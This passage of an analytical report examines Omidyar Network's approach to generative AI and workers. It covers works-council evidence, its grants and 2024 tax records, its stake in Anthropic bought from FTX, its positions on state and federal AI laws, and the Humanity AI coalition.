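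Production workers at plants with councils were about 4 percentage points more likely to keep their jobs. Councils also raised the wages of older workers and those in routine jobs by around 3.5%, mostly by preventing cuts. The gap in training between plants with and without councils widened from 5 to 15 points as the plants adopted robots. Plants with councils bought better robots and had faster productivity growth afterwards, which counts against the idea that consultation only hinders firms.

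Robots in factories are not chatbots in offices, though, and a works council has far more power than Kubzansky's seat at the table. The evidence on AI itself is thinner. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026), in *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 440 German companies in 2025, all of them with works councils. About half of the councils took part in introducing new technology, but only 35% had a say at the planning stage, when managers make the main design decisions. The number of companies with a specific agreement on AI rose from 4 to 31 in a year. (The sample changed between the two surveys, but among the 160 companies in both, the number rose from 2 to 12.)

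Where managers reported productivity gains from AI, they said the gains reduced overtime in 70% of companies, reduced the intensity of work in 47% and led to staff cuts in 40%. This shows that employers have a choice about how to use the gains, but without a comparison group of companies that lack works councils, nobody can tell whether the councils influenced that choice. The Oxford Internet Institute calls this question "largely unstudied" and aims to answer it through *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, a project due to run until September 2028.

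Elsewhere, few unions have an agreement that addresses AI. Eurofound's *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* cites a 2024 report in which only 20% of the European service unions surveyed had one. Partnership on AI's *These 3 Agreements Secured AI Protections for 30,000 Union Workers* concludes from an Italian case that unions may not be able to "stop" AI tools but can help govern them.

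### When AI can do the whole task

A sceptic might still doubt that a say in deployment will protect jobs for long. Suppose the support company's 100 agents cost $50,000 a year each, and a new system answers 60% of the questions without help for $500,000 a year. Dropping 60 agents would save $2.5 million a year. If a union prevents that, a competitor without one can adopt the system, charge less and take the customers, and the jobs disappear anyway. A start-up that never employed any agents has no agents to consult. Claude's growing role in Anthropic's research suggests that AI is already taking over more than isolated steps.

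Bargaining could still make a big difference to the agents. If 15 of them leave voluntarily each year, the company could cut the 60 jobs over four years without dismissing anyone. With $1 million of the first year's saving, it could offer each of the 60 about $16,700 for retraining or severance. The German robot study offers some evidence that legal rights help workers in such a weak position. Works councils improved job retention only where employers could replace workers cheaply, because employers who couldn't kept their staff anyway. But the employers who could were replacing workers with other workers, and still needed somebody to do the job.

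A gradual reduction also harms people looking for work, because the company would hire almost no new agents for four years, the same pattern as in the payroll records. Works councils and unions represent people who already have jobs, so the group with the clearest losses since 2022 has no representative in the deployment discussions Kubzansky wants. The AFL-CIO and Microsoft did promise to support more apprenticeships, and a union could demand a minimum number of trainees in return for accepting AI.

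Unions would have to win such terms while companies still need the workers, because a strike by support agents hardly affects a company whose software answers every question. After that, workers would depend on legislation and taxes for their share of the gains.

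## How the approach was carried out: grants, an Anthropic stake and policy positions

Omidyar Network relies on other organisations to act on its ideas because it can't bargain with employers or pass laws. Since 2023 it has given them grants, bought shares in Anthropic and taken positions on state and federal legislation.

### The $30 million plan

The plan of December 2023 divided an initial $30 million among three areas, though Omidyar Network did not announce how much each would receive.

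One area was inclusion, which meant involving more kinds of people in the development and oversight of generative AI. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises red-teaming exercises for people outside the industry, would expand its auditing work and share its methods. The Collective Intelligence Project would run "AI Alignment Assemblies" to widen participation in debates about governing AI.

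Another area was competition and alternatives to the dominant companies. The AI Now Institute would research oversight and concentrated power. Economic Security Project Action, an advocacy group, would work with the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator on proposals for governing AI, including public options.

Under the same heading, Omidyar Network planned to invest in venture capital funds that would back companies using generative AI for medical diagnosis, chip design, electric car batteries and data analysis for small businesses. Of these areas, only chip design concerns an input that a few firms control. Companies in the other areas may be useful, but they would probably buy their AI from the large developers and so do little to replace them.

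Omidyar Network named the AFL-CIO Technology Institute as its partner on worker issues. It also promised to support ways of engaging with companies that let workers "determine how generative AI shapes their jobs", which goes much further than the seat at the table that Kubzansky asked for a few months later.

The plan was part of the ten-foundation pledge of more than $200 million. The Ford Foundation lists the other members as the Packard, Ford, Heising-Simons, MacArthur, Kapor and Mozilla foundations, Democracy Fund, Open Society Foundations and the Wallace Global Fund. The group adopted five aims that Vice President Kamala Harris had set out the same day: protecting democracy and rights, using AI in the public interest, empowering workers, making AI companies more accountable and developing international rules.

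The foundations agreed to align their grants but did not create a common fund. Their announcement also cites "ongoing work", so it's unclear how much of the $200 million was new. Omidyar Network's $30 million would make up at most 15% of the total.

### Where the money went

Two public records show some of the spending. Omidyar Network's list of investments gives approval dates up to March 2024 but no purposes. Its charitable foundation's tax return for 2024, *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation*, gives a short purpose for each grant but doesn't sort the grants by aim, so the grouping below is approximate.

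| Aim | Recipient | Paid in 2024 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Distributed AI Research Institute | $300,000 | Project support |
| Inclusion | Associated Press | $250,000 | Reporting on the effects of generative AI |
| Inclusion | Collective Intelligence Project | $223,000 | General support |
| Competition and alternatives | Open Markets Institute | $300,000 | $150,000 for AI research and education, $150,000 in general support |
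| Competition and alternatives | EleutherAI, which develops open language models | $250,000 | General support, in two payments |
| Competition and alternatives | Carnegie Mellon University | $250,000 | Open Forum for Artificial Intelligence |
| Competition and alternatives | AI Now Institute | $150,000 | Project support |
| Competition and alternatives | New York University | $99,964 | Pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a public computing programme |
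| Workers | AFL-CIO Technology Institute | $250,000 | Project support |

Adding the two records together would count some money twice. Omidyar Network approved grants of $250,000 each to the AFL-CIO institute, EleutherAI and the Associated Press in December 2023, and the foundation paid the grants in 2024. AI Now's $150,000 would probably be counted twice too, because it seems to match a November 2023 approval under the name of Aspiration, the nonprofit that hosts AI Now.

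Two partners from the December announcement appear in the list but not in the tax return. Omidyar Network approved $400,000 for Economic Security Project Action and $200,000 for Humane Intelligence in autumn 2023. It may have paid the grants that year or through its limited liability company.

The 2024 grants plainly for AI work totalled about $4.1 million, or 11% of the $38.1 million the foundation paid out. This total includes general support for groups that work mainly on AI, such as EleutherAI, but not for groups with wider interests. Only the grant to the AFL-CIO institute is clearly about jobs, and it makes up 6% of the AI money. The foundation gave far more to labour groups for purposes that don't mention AI, including $1.1 million to the California Coalition for Worker Power. A stronger labour movement might well bargain over AI too, but whether it did can't be determined from the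 foundation's tax return.

The foundation also made a smaller grant of $120,000 to the Aspen Institute for a project called "Beyond EA", which recalls Deb's disagreement with people who prioritize the risk of extinction. "EA" presumably stands for effective altruism, a movement whose donors have paid for much of the work on catastrophic risks from AI.

None of this can verify the full $30 million, because the tax return covers only the foundation and the limited liability company files no comparable public return. In March 2026, the Associated Press' *New CEO at Omidyar Network, Which Seeks to Loosen Silicon Valley's Grip* (2026) still put the generative AI portfolio at $30 million. Either the "expanded future investment" that Omidyar Network mentioned in 2023 had added little, or the reporter was repeating the original figure.

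The foundation's total giving has since fallen, from $37.7 million in grants awarded in 2024 to $23.5 million in 2025, according to Omidyar Network's *Financial Statements*. Its net assets grew from $378 million to $411 million during 2025, however. The accounts don't separate AI grants from the rest.

### The Anthropic shares

After the OpenAI crisis, Kubzansky heard that Anthropic was raising money. He called a contact there to ask whether the company would like an investor who cared about its mission as well as returns. According to ImpactAlpha, he was too late for that round, but he soon learned that FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, was selling nearly 30 million Anthropic shares.

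Kubzansky called the Ford Foundation's president and nearly a dozen other foundation heads. Some could not get approval before the auction deadline. In early 2024, Ford contributed $5 million, Omidyar Network $1.5 million and the Nathan Cummings Foundation $1 million, and together they bought just under 250,000 shares. Their $7.5 million was less than 1% of the $884 million sale. Omidyar Network (2024) reported just under 50,000 shares for itself, which matches the fifth of the money it contributed.

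The foundations received no special rights. They signed no side letters, which are separate agreements that sometimes give investors extra terms, and could only hope that Anthropic would consult them regularly. They also had no leverage as funders, because their money went to FTX's estate, not to Anthropic. Kubzansky recalled that a couple of foundations had pulled out, asking why such a rich company needed their money.

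Omidyar Network chose Anthropic partly because the company had consulted 1,000 Americans on the "constitution" that guides its Claude models. It also admired Anthropic's long-term benefit trust, which oversees some of the company's board seats, for creating "a buffer against direct investor influence". That buffer also limits Omidyar Network's own influence as an investor.

The purchase is harder to reconcile with Omidyar Network's case against concentration. When the foundations bought in, Amazon had paid $4 billion for its stake in Anthropic and Google had invested at least $2.5 billion. These ties have since grown much closer (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*). In June 2026 Google owned about 14% of Anthropic, and estimates put Amazon's share in the mid-to-high teens. Anthropic had promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services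 over ten years, and Amazon was selling Claude to its own cloud customers. Amazon by itself therefore supplied all four things on Deb's list: cash, cloud, compute and market distribution.

The purchase can reasonably be defended because FTX was going to sell the shares anyway, so it gave Amazon and Google nothing, and because Anthropic competes with Google and OpenAI. Nolan also reports that Amazon's preferred stock carries no votes and that a contract caps Google's stake at 15%. Anthropic can depend on the two companies without being controlled by them, as OpenAI can with Microsoft. Still, a supplier doesn't need votes to influence a customer that has committed to spending $100 billion with it. A critic of that arrangement could question it as a small shareholder, but Kubzansky's main request was about workers, and none of the replies ImpactAlpha reports deals with Amazon or Google.

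All three foundations acknowledged a risk of "impact washing", in which their reputations would make Anthropic look responsible even if it broke its promises. Each was prepared to sell its shares if that happened. Kubzansky also hoped to support others trying to hold the company to its commitments.

The threat to sell puts little financial pressure on Anthropic, since another investor would readily buy such a small holding. Publicly explaining a sale might embarrass the company, but the foundations would first have to decide what counts as a broken promise, and ImpactAlpha's article doesn't mention an agreed test.

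The foundations apparently still held their shares in the spring of 2026. ImpactAlpha's *Impact investors seek to assert human agency over the future of AI* describes the stake in the present tense and reports that its value had risen about 30-fold. The article gives the original investment as $5 million, which seems to be Ford's part alone. If Omidyar Network's share rose at the same rate, its $1.5 million had become about $45 million on paper, more than the budget for its entire generative AI plan.

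The shares will be difficult to trace from here. The foundation's accounts show no purchases in 2024 of the hardest-to-value investments, which normally include shares in a private company, so the limited liability company probably bought the stake. Anthropic has filed confidentially to list on the stock market, and a listing would make the stake much easier to sell.

Omidyar Network's stake also gives it a financial interest in Anthropic, whose regulation it tries to shape. Its 2025 statements on federal bans disclose that it invests in AI companies but don't name Anthropic.

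### State and federal law

In May 2025 a committee of the US House of Representatives approved a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Omidyar Network (2025) urged Congress to reject it. Kubzansky accepted one of the main arguments for the ban, that a "patch-work of muddled regulations" creates risks for investors. But he thought the answer was better rules, and he wanted Congress to learn from states considering outside evaluations of AI systems, whistleblower protection and systems for reporting harmful incidents.

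The patchwork of state laws is more awkward for Omidyar Network than Kubzansky's statement suggests because, as with audits, the cost of complying falls hardest on the small developers it wants to help. A single federal law would solve this, and Omidyar Network has consistently asked for one. The disagreement is about what to do until Congress passes it. A ban on state laws would remove the patchwork but leave many of the harms without specific rules. Omidyar Network would accept some inconsistency in the meantime.

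Omidyar Network took the same view of the White House's AI Action Plan in July. It welcomed the plan's support for open-source models, public research infrastructure, wider access to computing and a research hub on AI and the workforce, which overlap with its own 2023 proposals. It objected to the lack of rules on liability and rejected what it saw as the plan's premise, that regulation stifles innovation. It argued that safety rules for cars and medicines had built public trust and sped up adoption. That may be true of some rules, but its statement offers no evidence that it holds for AI.

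In December 2025 the Trump administration issued an executive order against state AI laws. Omidyar Network (2025) opposed it, and Kubzansky noted that 38 states had passed AI-related legislation that year, including Florida and Texas as well as California. He again asked for a federal framework built on the best state laws. Three months later, the Associated Press reported that Omidyar Network would keep funding advocates of regulation despite the order.

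California provided its clearest success. In October 2025 Omidyar Network (2025) celebrated nine new state laws that it had endorsed in August, in what it called its "most sweeping legislative engagement to date". By its own summary, they do the following:

- SB 53 sets up CalCompute, a public computing service, and protects whistleblowers at AI companies.
- SB 763 raises the penalties for breaking state antitrust law, and AB 325 applies that law to price-fixing by algorithm.
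- AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.
- AB 853 requires platforms that host generative AI to label AI-generated and altered content.
- AB 566 makes it easier to opt out of the sale of personal data, and SB 361 makes data brokers disclose more.
- AB 56 requires social media platforms to show warning labels to under-18s.
- AB 940 supports the state's quantum technology industry.

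Several of these match the 2023 position paper's calls for public alternatives and clear liability, and the antitrust laws go further than the paper did. Workers gained less from the laws. Deb, by then a senior vice president, said they would help ensure "that workers get protections from automated decision systems", but the organisation's summary of the nine describes no such protection. The only labour safeguard it lists is for whistleblowers in the AI industry.

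Omidyar Network thanked Economic Security Project Action, among other groups, for fighting for the bills. One idea can therefore be traced from a grant for work on public options to a law creating a public option. This doesn't show that the money made the difference, since many organisations campaigned for these laws. The nine bills are only the endorsed ones that became law, so they don't show how often endorsed bills succeeded.

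### Politics and the press

The Associated Press describes Omidyar Network as "left-leaning", and critics have some grounds for calling its grants partisan. In 2024 it gave $600,000 to Jawando's former employer, the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party. It also gave $300,000 to Democracy Forward, a legal group that has often sued the Trump administration.

The funding leans left, but not exclusively. American Compass, a conservative think tank that favours a stronger role for workers, received $325,000, and the Center for Christianity and Public Life received $215,000. Opposition to the federal ban also put Omidyar Network on the same side as Republican-led states with AI laws of their own. The funding's lean may make it harder to persuade a Republican Congress of the arguments about concentration or jobs, though it has no bearing on whether they are right.

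Some of the coverage comes from outlets with ties to Omidyar Network. The Associated Press is one of its grantees. ImpactAlpha discloses that Omidyar Network and the Ford Foundation have sponsored several of its projects, and that Ford is one of its investors. These ties are a reason to discount the favourable tone of ImpactAlpha's account of the Anthropic purchase, which relies almost entirely on the buyers, though they don't make the reported facts doubtful.

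### Humanity AI and a new chief executive

In October 2025, Omidyar Network and nine other foundations launched a second, larger coalition called Humanity AI, with $500 million to spend over five years. Six of the ten had joined the 2023 pledge. The other four were the Doris Duke, Lumina and Mellon foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment.

The MacArthur Foundation lists five priorities: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. The labour priority matches Omidyar Network's hope that AI will enhance people's work instead of replacing them. Competition is not on the list, although MacArthur's president warned against leaving decisions to "a handful of companies".

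Members will give most of the money through their own grants and a smaller share through a pooled fund. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes the pooled fund's first grants, announced in May 2026. Ten organisations received $500,000 each, including AI Now, Partnership on AI and TechEquity, which campaigns to hold the technology industry accountable. Another $3 million went to AI Civics, a project led by the research institute Data & Society that will begin with community meetings in public libraries.

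At least five of the 12 organisations involved had already received money from Omidyar Network's foundation in 2024. Established groups can start work quickly, but funding them again does little to widen participation. The remaining $10 million may do more to widen it. On 10 September, Humanity AI (2026) invited applications for projects led by communities, including people who "have not typically seen themselves as having a role in shaping AI". It will prioritise projects that use open models over those that use closed ones.

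Even this coalition's $500 million comes to only $100 million a year, and the five largest US technology firms spent 4,000 times that annual amount on capital investment in 2025. Kubzansky conceded to the Associated Press that large technology companies will always outspend philanthropy, and that foundations aren't known for coordinating well. The gap matters most for building alternatives, since the whole $30 million plan would not have paid for training GPT-4. It matters less for legislation, because laws bind companies regardless of their budgets, though companies can also spend heavily on lobbying against them.

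Kubzansky had by then announced his departure. Omidyar Network (2026) named Jawando as his successor on 11 March. She had joined in 2021, become president in 2025 and helped design the current strategy. She also co-chaired Humanity AI, and Kubzansky credited her with bringing in funders that had done little on AI before, such as Doris Duke and Lumina.

Jawando took over soon after the Trump administration retaliated against Anthropic for refusing to give the government unrestricted military use of its technology. She told the Associated Press that responsible AI "shouldn't be just one company's mantra" and that the country lacked a public framework for governing it. Her plans include more work with state legislatures and models for responsible data centres. She also wants to work with groups such as the Model Alliance, which championed a New York law requiring fashion workers' consent before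 anyone makes a digital replica of them.

Kubzansky left to set up an investor network and a fund. ImpactAlpha reports that the fund will invest in AI safety technology, such as tools for auditing algorithms and detecting deepfakes.
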